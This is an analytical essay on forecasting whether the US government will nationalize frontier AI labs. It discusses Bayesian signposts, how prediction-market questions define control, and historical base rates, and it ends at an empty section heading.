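# Designing and weighting signposts for forecasts of AI lab nationalization

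## What is being forecast and what a signpost does

A government nationalizes an AI lab when it takes over a company that builds the most advanced artificial intelligence. The government may buy or seize the company, or it may leave ownership unchanged and take the final say over which systems the company trains and releases. The US government has done neither to any leading lab. Forecasters disagree about whether and how soon it will. In 2026, officials, senators and the companies began to argue about it in public.

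### The labs and the case for controlling them

A frontier AI lab is a company that can train models ranking among the best in the world at the time. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former engineer at one of these labs, counts only three or four: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI. They partly resemble heavy industry, because they hold land, grid connections, gas turbines and vast numbers of chips, and turn a raw material, data, into a product other businesses depend on. But unlike a steel mill, a lab has no recipe to follow. Its results depend on guesswork and on a handful of researchers, many of them already rich, whom California law leaves free to join a competitor. Each good model also helps its makers write the software for the next one, so a lab that falls a little behind tends to fall further behind.

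Military and intelligence use gives a government its most obvious reason to want control. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports from June 2026 that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, then Anthropic's most capable model, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. An agency that relies on such a tool will want to be sure of keeping it, and a private supplier can refuse to provide it. Another reason is the risk of theft. Anyone who copies the file containing a trained model's weights has the model, and many advocates of a government project doubt that any company can protect that file from a determined foreign intelligence service. A third motive is economic. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the big AI companies so that it shares in their profits.

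It is uncertain whether a takeover would deliver any of this. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project built from today's supply chain could carry Chinese "trojan horses" into its own data centers, and that moving the supply chain home would take years. In a thought experiment by jhallard, the former engineer, the government demands and gets a model on its own terms, then a version retrained to drop its refusals. Meanwhile, work slows, a few senior researchers leave, and investors lower the company's valuation. Officials have to rescue it with loan guarantees in exchange for board seats, and end up in control of a lab that is no longer at the frontier. The scenario assumes that a single company resists and that rivals are ready to hire its staff, but a government that foresaw this outcome would have a reason to stop short of a takeover.

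### Three end states

A forecast needs a list of the lasting arrangements, or end states, that might follow. Three will do.

Under nationalization, the government owns an AI lab or has the final say over what it trains and releases. Nuclear weapons are the familiar comparison, because private companies make components but may not possess a finished bomb. Similarly, engineers at a nationalized lab might keep their jobs and even their employer, while a government official decides whether the next model is trained and who may use it.

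Partnership leaves the labs private but gives the government an ongoing, binding role in their work. The defense industry already works somewhat like this. Five companies (Lockheed Martin, RTX, General Dynamics, Boeing and Northrop Grumman) receive about a third of the Defense Department's annual contract obligations, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). They have shareholders and chief executives, and Boeing can choose who buys its airliners, but it can sell a stealth fighter only to the government.

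In an arm's-length relationship, the government is only a customer and general regulator of the lab. Agencies buy access to a model much as they buy office software, and the lab follows the same laws as the rest of its industry. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a similar world, which they call Light-Touch, and doubt that it can last. They expect governments to become more involved as AI gains military and economic importance, and they have found no credible account of how the arrangement would stay stable.

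### Who expects what

The best-known forecast of a takeover is *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. It holds that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, is "strikingly plausible" by 2027. Its chapter on government, *IV. The Project*, predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. In this scenario, the leading labs merge more or less voluntarily, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site. Aschenbrenner insists that the claim is descriptive. He thinks officials who come to see AI as a decisive weapon will not leave it with a startup, regardless of anyone's politics.

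Two features of the forecast make it hard to test. First, it does not require formal ownership. Aschenbrenner allows that the labs might deal with the Pentagon as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does, which sounds like partnership, but he also puts the government "at the helm", which sounds like nationalization. Second, it predicts a long quiet period followed by a rush of government action. His precedents are the spring of 2020, when Washington went from complacency about Covid to spending trillions within weeks, and the atomic bomb, where more than two years passed between Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt and a full-scale effort in December 1941.

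Another school of thought expects government control to grow step by step while ownership stays private. The Cairo Review describes a sequence in which the government first learns what labs are doing through reports and tests, then attaches conditions to some training runs and releases, and then draws the labs into classified work and claims priority on their capacity. Outright seizure remains a last resort for a crisis, partly because it would raise questions of compensation, intellectual property and constitutional law that no one could settle quickly.

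Others want the government to keep out. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026 by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Adam Thierer opposes both "hard" nationalization, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" nationalization, in which the government takes shares or a cut of the profits. He argues that markets reveal which ideas work as many firms try different things and succeed or fail. If officials co-owned AI systems, he says, they would have to choose which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop, and competition would stagnate. He prefers to address the problems that prompt calls for government control through broad-based taxes and rules that apply to all firms.

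Thierer's argument is about what the government should do, and it becomes a forecast only if we also assume that officials will agree with him. Likewise, on the other side, the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for a public takeover in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* in October 2026. His call is some evidence about political pressure but very little about what a president will sign.

### The events of 2026

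In February, during a dispute with Anthropic over the military use of its models, the Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law that lets the president prioritize and direct certain private production for national defense. It eventually designated the company a supply-chain risk. In April, Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release. On June 5, President Trump said the government might take equity stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Also that month, an executive order invited labs to show officials new models before release, and the government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5. On July 2, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) relayed a report of talks about a smaller gift of shares. By September 15, technology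 executives were asking for regulation while Trump and Congress held back, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

### How one event should change a forecast

Anyone who followed those months had to decide how much each event should change their mind. A signpost lets forecasters make that decision in advance. It is an observable event, specified beforehand, whose occurrence or absence should change the probabilities of the end states. The word is often used more loosely. The Cairo Review, for instance, calls Anthropic's June essay on self-improving AI systems "a critical signpost", but it applied the label after the essay was published. Choosing signposts beforehand matters because almost any striking event can look, in hindsight, like a step toward whatever the observer already expected.

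The calculation starts from a prior, the probability that a forecaster gives an outcome before counting the new evidence. If the prior for nationalization is 10%, the odds are 1 to 9, which is the ratio of the chance that it happens to the chance that it does not.

Now take a possible signpost from Aschenbrenner's story: by a stated date, a leading lab moves its core research team to a site that the government secures. Suppose the forecaster thinks this has a 60% chance of happening if the country is heading for nationalization, and a 20% chance if it is heading anywhere else. The likelihood ratio is the first number divided by the second, here 3. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, then takes one line:

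new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds of 1 to 9, multiplied by 3, become 3 to 9. That is 3 chances in 12, or 25%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Imagine 1,000 possible futures, of which 100 end in nationalization. The team moves in 60 of those 100 and in 180 of the other 900. Of the 240 futures in which it moves, 60 end in nationalization, or 25%.

If the team has not moved by the date, that is also evidence. The chance of no move is 40% if nationalization is coming and 80% otherwise, so the odds halve to 1 to 18, or about 5%. Before the date, the estimate has a 24% chance of rising to 25% and a 76% chance of falling to about 5%, which average out to the original 10%. A forecaster who expects a signpost to raise the estimate on average should already have a higher estimate.

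With three end states, the forecaster needs a probability of the event under each one. The figures below are again invented, and chosen to match the example.

| End state | Prior | Chance of the move under it | Prior × chance | Probability after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalization | 10% | 60% | 6.0% | 25% |
| Partnership | 60% | 28% | 16.8% | 70% |
| Arm's-length relation | 30% | 4% | 1.2% | 5% |

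The last column divides each product by their sum, 24%. Nationalization has become more likely, but partnership is still far ahead, and the arm's-length relation has lost the most probability. The move is 15 times as probable under nationalization as under an arm's-length relation, but only about twice as probable as under partnership. It is therefore strong evidence for nationalization over an arm's-length relation, but weak evidence for nationalization over partnership. Reporting only that the odds of takeover more than doubled would be correct, but it would omit most of what the forecaster learned.

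The formula does not include how dramatic an event looks. Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Defense Department is newsworthy, and *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) counts it as a partial success for Aschenbrenner. But the government is a customer in all three end states, so a contract of this kind has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should move a forecast very little.

### Five difficulties

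Choosing the probabilities for a real signpost is harder than multiplying them, partly because they depend on timing. Dubach checked Aschenbrenner's political predictions against events up to May 21, 2026, and found no merger of labs, no trillions from Congress and no use of the Defense Production Act for such a project. This may be only weak evidence against the forecast, because its deadline runs to 2028 and it includes a late rush. A forecaster might put the chance of seeing none of these events by mid-2026 at 90% if nationalization is coming and 100% if it isn't. The ratio is then 0.9, and a 10% estimate drops only to about 9%. The absence of these events will count for more as 2028 runs out.

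Forecasts of nationalization can also be ambiguous, partly because writers use "soft nationalization" to mean different things. *Fortune*, quoted in Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, speculated that forcing a contract on Anthropic would have been "a sort of soft nationalization". Thierer uses "soft" for shares and profit-sharing, and The Cairo Review uses it for a gradual build-up of oversight that it describes as already under way. Three forecasters could each say that soft nationalization had happened and mean three different events, at least one of which is compatible with a lasting partnership.

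Officials don't always carry out their threats. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened compulsion and then chose a different penalty. To weigh the next threat, a forecaster has to know how often officials make such threats when no takeover follows, because that frequency is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. People tend to remember the threats that came true, so they underestimate the denominator and overestimate the ratio.

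Governments also reverse themselves. In May 2025, the Trump administration scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of Biden-era limits on chip exports, within months of its publication. A forecaster who correctly read the rule as a step toward tight state control would still have been wrong about how long it would last. End states are lasting arrangements, so a signpost that the next president can reverse alone deserves a smaller ratio than one that would take an act of Congress to undo.

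Finally, signals can conflict. In June 2026 the president talked of owning part of the labs, while his executive order did not require them to get a license for new models. A forecaster can multiply a likelihood ratio above 1 by one below 1 to offset them, but only if each event is separate evidence. The same condition applies to signals that agree. Two separate events with a ratio of 3 each would raise a 10% forecast to 50%, but if both came out of a single White House meeting, the second may add almost nothing to the first.

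## Defining the outcomes so that a forecast can be scored

People can score a forecast only if they agree afterwards on what happened. One common method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the result, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives nationalization a 20% chance, and the government then buys a tenth of OpenAI. The forecast scores 0.64 if the judge calls that nationalization and 0.04 if not, even though the forecaster's skill is the same. To avoid this, forecasters have to write down beforehand which powers count, over which companies, and on what date.

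### Five kinds of control

The Cairo Review warns that the word "nationalization" can obscure the real issues of who holds a model, who may release it, who gets access and who has final authority. Sorting these powers into five dimensions helps because a government can gain one without the others.

Ownership means shares and the votes attached to them. A government that held half of a lab's shares, all non-voting, would receive half of any dividend but have no vote on how the lab is run.

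Authority over training is the power to start or stop a training run, the long computation that produces a model. The power to stop runs is easier to establish than the power to start them. A permit system for large runs lets officials forbid a run, but it doesn't let them make a company train a model it doesn't want.

Authority over release is the power to decide who may use a finished model and when. The government briefly used this power over Fable 5 in June 2026 without changing who owned Anthropic.

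Guaranteed access is the right to use a model even for purposes the company dislikes. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about this kind of access. Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon could have won the dispute without gaining any say over the next model.

Finally, a claim on revenue may take the form of dividends, a share of profits or a special tax.

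Control over training and release matters most to a forecast of nationalization, because it determines which systems exist and who can use them. Voting shares matter because whoever holds enough of them can take that control. Access and revenue are weaker evidence, because any government can buy access as a customer and raise revenue through taxes.

### The trouble with "soft nationalization"

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, describe in detail how the US government could gain more control over AI labs without owning them, a process they call soft nationalization. They expect the government to choose from a list of policy levers and to use more of them as its security concerns grow.

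Their list has thirteen sets of levers in four groups. Management levers include oversight of a lab's daily business and joint projects with the government. Operational levers limit what a lab may develop, whom it may serve, how customers may use its models and how much computing power it may use. Security levers cover staff, research secrets, cybersecurity and the containment of dangerous models. Financial levers are shareholdings and special treatment of profits. The levers in each set range from mild to severe. Rules on personnel, for example, might limit what researchers can disclose or, in an extreme case, require them to work for the government.

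Cheng and Katzke think total nationalization is unlikely. American policymakers favor private competition, and parent companies such as Google and Microsoft are each worth more than a trillion dollars and have built their long-term plans around their AI models. Taking only the lab would still hurt shareholders and provoke a legal fight. Critics answer that a government truly frightened by superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would override these obstacles and end up with full nationalization or something indistinguishable from it.

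The label "soft nationalization" is also too broad. It covers levers ranging from a reporting rule to the outright purchase of a company, so almost anything the government does counts. Only complete inaction would refute the forecast, and hardly anyone expects that. Cheng and Katzke defend the label on the grounds that owning AI and controlling it are different things. Washington probably wants control over particular matters, such as cyber operations, weapons and China's access to the technology, and may gain little from ownership as well. Anyone who waits for a change of ownership will therefore miss most of what happens.

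That is a good reason to watch control, but the label still isn't testable. A forecaster can fix this by naming the lever, the lab and the date. Cheng and Katzke's theory does contain one claim that could turn out false, that the government will turn to total nationalization only as a last resort. It would be false if the government seized a lab before trying licensing or priority contracts.

### What the public questions count

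Several websites publish probabilities for some form of takeover. Metaculus combines its users' forecasts without any trading. Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money, and Kalshi is one that uses real money. A market contract that sells for 40 cents and pays a dollar if the event happens implies a probability of about 40%.

In October 2025, Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) stood at 20% with 82 forecasters, down from 23% with 58. Read literally, the title covers a ten-person startup as well as OpenAI. A narrower question, Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI*, is about whether those developers will belong to a nationalized body. Its median was 12% among 69 forecasters in late 2024. The title specifies no deadline or country, so some of that 12% may reflect possible nationalization in China.

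Manifold's *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized* resolves yes if leading news networks or the government call an event a nationalization, or if a government project becomes the country's leading lab. It excludes relations that merely resemble those with military contractors. Relying on labels is a weakness because people can describe similar arrangements differently. In June 2026, Trump described public stakes in the labs as "a partnership", according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A month later, Techdirt used "nationalize" for government ownership stakes in the headline *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026). Techdirt is a technology blog, so its headline would not settle the question, but a television network could use the same one. An administration could also take the final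 say over a lab and still call the arrangement a partnership.

Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* has the most careful rules. Hard nationalization requires the federal government to hold either a majority of ownership and votes or comprehensive control. Control is comprehensive if most of four conditions hold: all staff become federal employees with security clearances, the government appoints or approves executives, it owns and classifies all the research, and it alone may legally distribute the products.

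Soft nationalization requires control in two of three categories (management, operations and finance), which nearly repeat Cheng and Katzke's headings. One item is enough to satisfy a category, and the items range from drastic, such as federal approval of executive appointments, to mild, such as mandatory cybersecurity rules stricter than the industry's norm. A lab that followed such cybersecurity rules and paid the Treasury a share of its profits would count as softly nationalized, even if no official saw its models before release. The soft test also mistakenly names only OpenAI, although people are trading on it for every company listed.

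Kalshi's takeover contract pays if the government takes "operational control" of any private AI company or project before 2030. PredictMarketCap, a price-tracking site, reproduces a one-sentence rule that does not define the term. The contract stood at 37% on March 18, 2026, and at 40% in June, according to Octagon AI, another tracker.

The exchange is much more exact about shares. Solflare's *Which companies will the US take a stake in before 2027?* reproduces its rules for a contract on stakes of any size. Direct shares, convertible rights and holdings through a vehicle that the government wholly controls all count, while bonds and loans do not. Crossing the threshold once is enough, even if the government later sells. A related contract asks whether the government will take at least 1% of both OpenAI and Anthropic before January 20, 2029. It traded at about 50% in the summer of 2026, after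 a jump in June. A judge could easily settle this contract, but a 1% stake is almost no evidence that the government controls a company.

| Source of the question | What has to happen | Deadline | Probability | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | First AGI developer is part of a nationalized organization | None | 12% | Late 2024 |
| Metaculus | Government takes control of any US AI company or project | Before 2029 | 20% | October 2025 |
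| Manifold | News networks or government call it nationalization | By 2030 | 31% | February 2025 |
| Octagon AI, for Kalshi | Government takes operational control of any private AI company or project | Before 2030 | 40% | June 2026 |
| Manifold, "hard" | Majority ownership or comprehensive control of any frontier company | By January 1, 2030 | 47% | September 2025 |
| Kalshi | Government holds 1% of both OpenAI and Anthropic | Before January 20, 2029 | About 50% | Summer 2026 |
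| Manifold, "soft" | Two of three kinds of control at any frontier company | By January 1, 2030 | 78% | September 2025 |

### How much of the spread is wording

The probabilities in the table run from 12% to 78%. The two Manifold definitions best show the effect of wording because they share a page, a deadline and a list of companies. Switching from the "hard" definition to the "soft" one roughly doubles the probability for each named lab, from 21% to 49% for OpenAI, 25% to 50% for Anthropic, 19% to 39% for Google DeepMind and 30% to 56% for xAI. The probability for any frontier company rises from 47% to 78%. These increases range from 20 to 31 points.

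The deadline also affects the probability. Kalshi traders gave about a 20% chance of any federal stake in OpenAI before 2027, but about a 50% chance of stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic by January 2029. The later contract requires more to happen, so the two extra years must account for its higher price.

The two questions about taking control of "any" company or project are close in meaning, yet the forecast was 20% on Metaculus and 40% on Kalshi. Part of the gap comes from Kalshi's extra year. A 20% chance between October 2025 and the end of 2028 is about 7% a year, and another year at that rate raises the total to about 25%. Kalshi's phrase "operational control" is, if anything, narrower than "control", so the wording should have lowered its number. The other 15 points must come from the eight months of news between the readings, the different groups of forecasters, or thin trading.

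Thin trading could explain a good deal. Only 419 of the Kalshi contracts had been traded, and the price fell nine points on April 16 and regained them on April 18 for no reason that Octagon AI could find. Accrue's *Which companies will the US take a stake in* lists prices from mid-July 2026 on Polymarket, another real-money exchange. Those prices implied a 16% chance of a federal stake in OpenAI and a 20% chance of one in Anthropic. The Anthropic contract had just dropped by 24.5 cents, and only about $1,000 had been traded on each company.

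Sometimes a question with a looser test has a lower price. In September 2025, Manifold's *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029*, which counts "ownership or control", stood at 23%, while the site's stricter "hard" question stood at 47%. The "hard" question runs a year longer, and an extra year would lift 23% to about 29%. It also covers more companies, including firms that have spent as little as $10 million on computing to train a very large model. Some of the gap probably still reflects only the opinions of a handful of people trading play money. A forecaster who uses these prices as a prior should give little weight to differences of less than about ten points.

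### Five awkward cases

A non-voting minority stake changes ownership and revenue but none of the powers over models. Such a stake is a realistic possibility. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (2026) describes a rapidly growing federal portfolio of stakes in private companies, and the government already owns part of the chipmaker Intel. Kalshi's rules would count the stake, while Manifold's "hard" test would not. Even a question about ownership alone can be ambiguous. Manifold's *US govt owns >=5% equity in OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet or Meta* would count an Intel-style deal but not a federal investment in a fund that holds the shares, and its creator is unsure about other complex arrangements.

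Under a compulsory production order, the government would use the Defense Production Act to put its own orders ahead of a lab's other customers. It would gain guaranteed access, perhaps for a few months, but no general power over training or release. Another Manifold question asks whether the government will either take over OpenAI or use the act on it by mid-2030. But President Biden's 2023 executive order used the act only to make developers report on their models and computing clusters, as The Cairo Review notes. If a similar reporting order settled the question, a forecaster would learn nothing about a takeover.

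The Fable 5 restriction shows how hard it is to classify a veto over one release. The government said it had learned of a way around the model's safeguards but gave no specifics. Amazon's cloud division had reportedly raised the alarm, and Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited. No settled procedure determined who had the authority to decide. Manifold's *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?*, at 14%, counts the power to override the company's leadership on the "deployment of AI models". On a literal reading, one blocked release could meet that criterion. A better rule would require a continuing power over releases.

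Another hard case is a consortium of private labs under federal direction, in which the companies survive while their best researchers work on a common project. IAPS's *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* reports that participants in a forecasting workshop thought a government-led project was more likely to take this form than that of a nationalized company, by 14% to 4%. Existing questions treat it inconsistently. Manifold's *Will the US government take control of Anthropic or its major technologies* requires "direct managerial authority", but its creator leaned toward counting a forced federal project when a trader asked about one. The Manifold question about news networks would exclude the same consortium if it looked like military contracting. The classification should depend on whether a member can refuse an instruction about its own best model.

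The last case is an insolvent lab. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes that if the two companies fail financially, the government should turn their research arms into national laboratories and run their data centers like public utilities. Rescue and seizure are easy to confuse. After writing *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Ackerman (2026) had to explain to angry readers that his call for public ownership was not a call for a bailout. Either a rescue or a seizure could leave the government with all the votes, so both should count as nationalization unless officials have a firm date for selling. But someone who predicted a takeover for military reasons should not get credit for one caused by bankruptcy, so it would help to forecast the motive as a separate question.

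### Why formal seizure is a poor marker in China

The Cairo Review calls the Chinese arrangement "state steering". Officials can influence a private lab through party channels, cybersecurity reviews, data rules, model registration, government purchasing and the allocation of computing power, so they have little need to own it.

Seizure could also set a lab back, because China's leading labs depend on young engineers, open research and commercial competition. A lab that lost its best people could fall behind even with privileged access to state computers. Beijing's policy documents accordingly stress attracting talent and supporting private firms. Even in an acute crisis over Taiwan, or if an indispensable lab resisted guidance, The Cairo Review expects tighter licensing, a larger party presence in the company and direct instructions before any expropriation.

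The answer to a question about ownership could therefore stay "no" for years while the state decided what a private lab released. Suppose the chance of a formal seizure within five years is 5% if state control is becoming very tight and 1% if it is not. The likelihood ratio of seeing no seizure is then 95% divided by 99%, or 0.96, so a forecaster would learn almost nothing about control from five years without a seizure.

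For China, it is better to forecast whether the state has ordered a named lab to train, stop or withhold a particular model than whether it could give the lab orders. If the power to give orders were enough, every Chinese lab would already count as nationalized and the question would have no uncertainty left. American labs would be in much the same position because of unused emergency powers. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in military industry, whereas Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency. Orders to Chinese labs may stay private, so a forecaster will often have to rely on indirect evidence.

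### Working definitions for the United States

The definitions below apply to four labs, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, on January 1, 2030. Several of the public questions use the same deadline, which falls almost a year into the next presidential term, after a new administration will have had a chance to undo what it dislikes. An arrangement counts only if it is in force on that date and not due to lapse within the following year. A successor company counts if it inherits most of a lab's staff and intellectual property, as on Manifold.

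The outcome is **nationalization** if, at any of the four labs, the federal government holds at least half of the voting rights or has the final say over the most capable models. Final say means that officials can both order and forbid the training and release of those models, over the company's objection and for any reason they choose. This power must come from a law, order, contract or court ruling that already applies to the lab, so an emergency statute that nobody has invoked does not count.

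The outcome is **partnership** if no lab meets that test but the government has a binding role in the work of at least one. It might approve individual training runs or releases, hold a voting board seat or veto shares, or have a right to early access or a first claim on the lab's capacity. An ordinary contract that the company can end at short notice does not qualify.

In every other case, the outcome is an **arm's-length relation**, even if the government holds a passive stake. Exactly one of the three definitions always applies.

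The boundary around partnership is a matter of judgment. The Food and Drug Administration decides whether each new drug may go on sale, which people call regulation. A similar agency for AI models would count as partnership here, because it would make binding decisions about a lab's individual products. General rules that a lab follows without asking permission would still count as arm's-length.

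| Case | What the government gains | End state |
|---|---|---|
| Non-voting minority stake | Part ownership, revenue | Arm's-length relation |
| Compulsory production order | Access | Partnership if it continues, arm's-length if it soon lapses |
| Veto over one release | One decision | Arm's-length relation, unless a continuing power lies behind it |
| Consortium under federal direction | Access, some say over training and release | Nationalization if members cannot refuse, otherwise partnership |
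| Takeover of an insolvent lab | Voting control | Nationalization, unless a sale is due within a year |

If the evidence is unclear on the day, the judge waits 30 days and then chooses the lower level of control that the evidence supports. Manifold has a similar rule. Such a rule would score a secret arrangement too low and might miss informal pressure entirely. By these definitions, the United States had an arm's-length relation with its labs after the June 2026 executive order, because the order's 30-day early-access channel was voluntary. Yet The Cairo Review mentions reports that several AI executives believed officials expected early access anyway. If a lab that refused were to lose contracts or face a restriction like the one on Fable 5, the arrangement would not be voluntary in practice, but a forecaster would need evidence of those penalties to recognize this.

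## Starting probabilities from who controlled past technologies

Bayes' rule requires a starting probability, called a prior. The US government has never taken over an AI lab, so forecasters base their prior on the history of other technologies. They choose a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the new one, and calculate the base rate, the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred. If the government led the development of 3 out of 10 comparable technologies, someone who knows nothing else about the eleventh should start at 30%.

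A forecaster usually knows something besides the base rate. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes the standard way to combine the two, which is to move the best guess toward the class average and widen the range of uncertainty toward the range found in the class. For example, a forecaster who guesses 10% and gives half the weight to a base rate of 30% ends at 20%.

The method works best with many cases. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) compares 43 expert forecasts of Amazon's sales growth with the record of 1,073 similar firms. Far fewer technologies resemble advanced AI, so forecasters have to pick a few by hand. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) warns that people who pick cases by hand favor the ones that come to mind most easily. For government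 control of dangerous technology, the Manhattan Project comes to mind most easily.

Analogies can improve forecasts. Green and Armstrong's *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007) tested predictions of the decisions people made in eight conflicts. Unaided experts were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Forecasts derived from the experts' lists of similar cases were right 46% of the time. The figure rose to 60% for experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, but nobody has direct experience of a government taking over an AI lab.

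### The IAPS workshop

In 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) ran a three-hour online workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The experts had worked in places such as the Defense Department, the CIA and the public-sector divisions of two major AI companies. IAPS uses "AIR-10" for an AI system that makes leading research teams ten times as fast at improving algorithms. It asked the participants to assume that someone in the United States builds the first AIR-10 by the end of 2035, and to estimate the probability that a government-led project built and acquired it.

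Under the workshop's definition, a project is government-led if the government both decides when training starts and stops and acquires the finished model to use as it sees fit. This would exclude a hypothetical project in which the White House receives daily reports on a company's training run and could halt it, but never does, and the company releases the model itself. It would also exclude a case in which companies must by law give the government a copy of any model with certain military abilities, but officials play no part in training.

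The workshop followed the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), a variant of the Delphi method in which participants share their reasoning but don't have to agree. Each participant first worked alone, writing down a forecast and the reasons for it. They then saw each other's forecasts under pseudonyms, looked at historical data, discussed their disagreements with a facilitator's help and gave final answers, which IAPS averaged.

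The average was 34%, with the policy experts averaging 40% and the forecasters 28%. Each participant also gave a range that they were 90% confident would contain the answer of a perfectly rational and fully informed forecaster. These ranges averaged 11% to 61%. The overall figure breaks down into five scenarios, which the last column of the table classifies by the working definitions of the end states.

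| Scenario | Probability | End state |
|---|---|---|
| The government coordinates several labs in a consortium | 14% | Nationalization if members cannot refuse, otherwise partnership |
| One company builds the system under a voluntary contract | 9% | Usually partnership |
| A government lab builds it from start to finish | 4% | Nationalization if the lab is a company taken over earlier |
| The government takes over a company's project midway | 4% | Nationalization |
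| The government compels one company to build it | 3% | Partnership, or nationalization if officials also control release |

Four participants favored the consortium because they thought the government would not want to pick a winner among the companies. One added that a consortium might need only coordination, not a large appropriation from Congress. Four doubted that a government lab could catch up with the industry in computing power and talent. Three thought the public and lobbyists would oppose a takeover midway, and two expected officials to act only after seeing an impressive finished model, which would be too late to count.

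### Why equal weights gave 59% and participants gave 34%

The historical data consisted of 35 American innovations in five reference classes.

| Reference class | Why AI might belong | Share led by the government |
|---|---|---|
| Past AI developments | The same field, with the same habits of private development | 23% |
| General-purpose technologies | Uses across the whole economy | 40% |
| Key dual-use technologies | Both beneficial and harmful applications | 57% |
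| Ambitious science and engineering goals | Difficult, with an uncertain payoff | 63% |
| Megaprojects | Cost above 0.1% of US GDP | 78% |

The plain average of the five shares is 52%. IAPS gave participants an interactive tool that let them weight each class by its relevance, and with equal weights it produced 59%. The tool's figure is higher because it uses linear regression to estimate how much each feature raises or lowers the chance of government leadership, then predicts the result for a technology that has all the features. For example, if ordinary technologies were government-led 30% of the time, high cost added 20 points and military usefulness added 15, a costly technology with military uses would get 65%, which is more than the average for either costly or military technologies.

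Eight of the eleven participants said the data led them to raise their forecasts, though not by much. Those who named a class mentioned megaprojects most often. Their reasons for staying low were mostly facts about the present that the historical data leaves out. Four expected the government to let companies lead, because of its pro-market principles or its lack of expertise. Four thought AIR-10 might arrive before a slow-moving government had organized a project. Someone whose initial guess was 25% would reach 34% by giving the tool's 59% estimate about a quarter of the weight. Discounting the tool that much seems reasonable, since its 90% interval ran from 21% to 88%.

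Differences among participants' initial forecasts accounted for about 90% of the differences among their final ones (R² = 0.9), so the skeptics at the start were still the skeptics at the end. R² alone does not show that the forecasts changed little, since it would have been 1 if all eleven participants had added ten points, but IAPS found separately that most changes were small. Participants disagreed about how officials would behave and how soon AI would advance, and neither the data nor three hours of conversation could settle those questions. The average width of their 90% ranges also hardly changed, going from 48.9 to 50.1 points. Participants saw the data and one another's forecasts at the same stage, so only their written comments show which of the two led them to change a forecast.

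### The 28% base rate

*Will the US Government Control the First AGI*, a post on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, examines who controlled 27.5 important innovations between 1886 and 2023. It counts an innovation as government-controlled if the government could make at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying it. The laser scores 0 for government control, a synthetic poliovirus made in 2002 scores 1, and the electronic computer scores 0.33 because several bodies developed it under different arrangements. The scores add up to 7.7, or 28% of the 27.5 innovations.

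The author then considers adjusting the base rate for war and cost. During the world wars and the Cold War, the government controlled 5.37 of 15.5 innovations (35%), compared with 2.33 of 12 (19%) in other years. The author's illustrative base rate is 30% if the next ten years bring a cold war with China and 20% if they are peaceful. Cost also seems to matter. The government controlled 3 of the 8 innovations (38%) that cost as large a share of the economy as a billion-dollar project would today, compared with 24% of the cheaper ones. Because advanced AI is expensive, the author counts each costly case three times, which raises the overall rate to 31%. Multiplying the wartime and cost adjustments would count some evidence twice, because some projects, such as the atomic bomb, were both costly and military.

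One IAPS participant thought that government-led technology projects had become rarer since the Cold War. The post found no clear decline, though a sample this small could easily hide one.

The forecasters at the workshop also averaged 28%, but this is a coincidence. The post and the IAPS report are not independent, because the post takes its cases from an unpublished 2023 collection by Bill Anderson-Samways, who later wrote the IAPS report with Oscar Delaney. IAPS leaves out the automobile because it was not a purely American development, while the post includes it and scores it 0. Including foreign inventions suits the post's question of whether the US government will control the first AGI, wherever it is built. A forecast about American labs should exclude them. For example, if 10 of the 27.5 came from abroad and all scored 0, the rate among the rest would be 44%.

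### What a few dozen hand-coded cases can support

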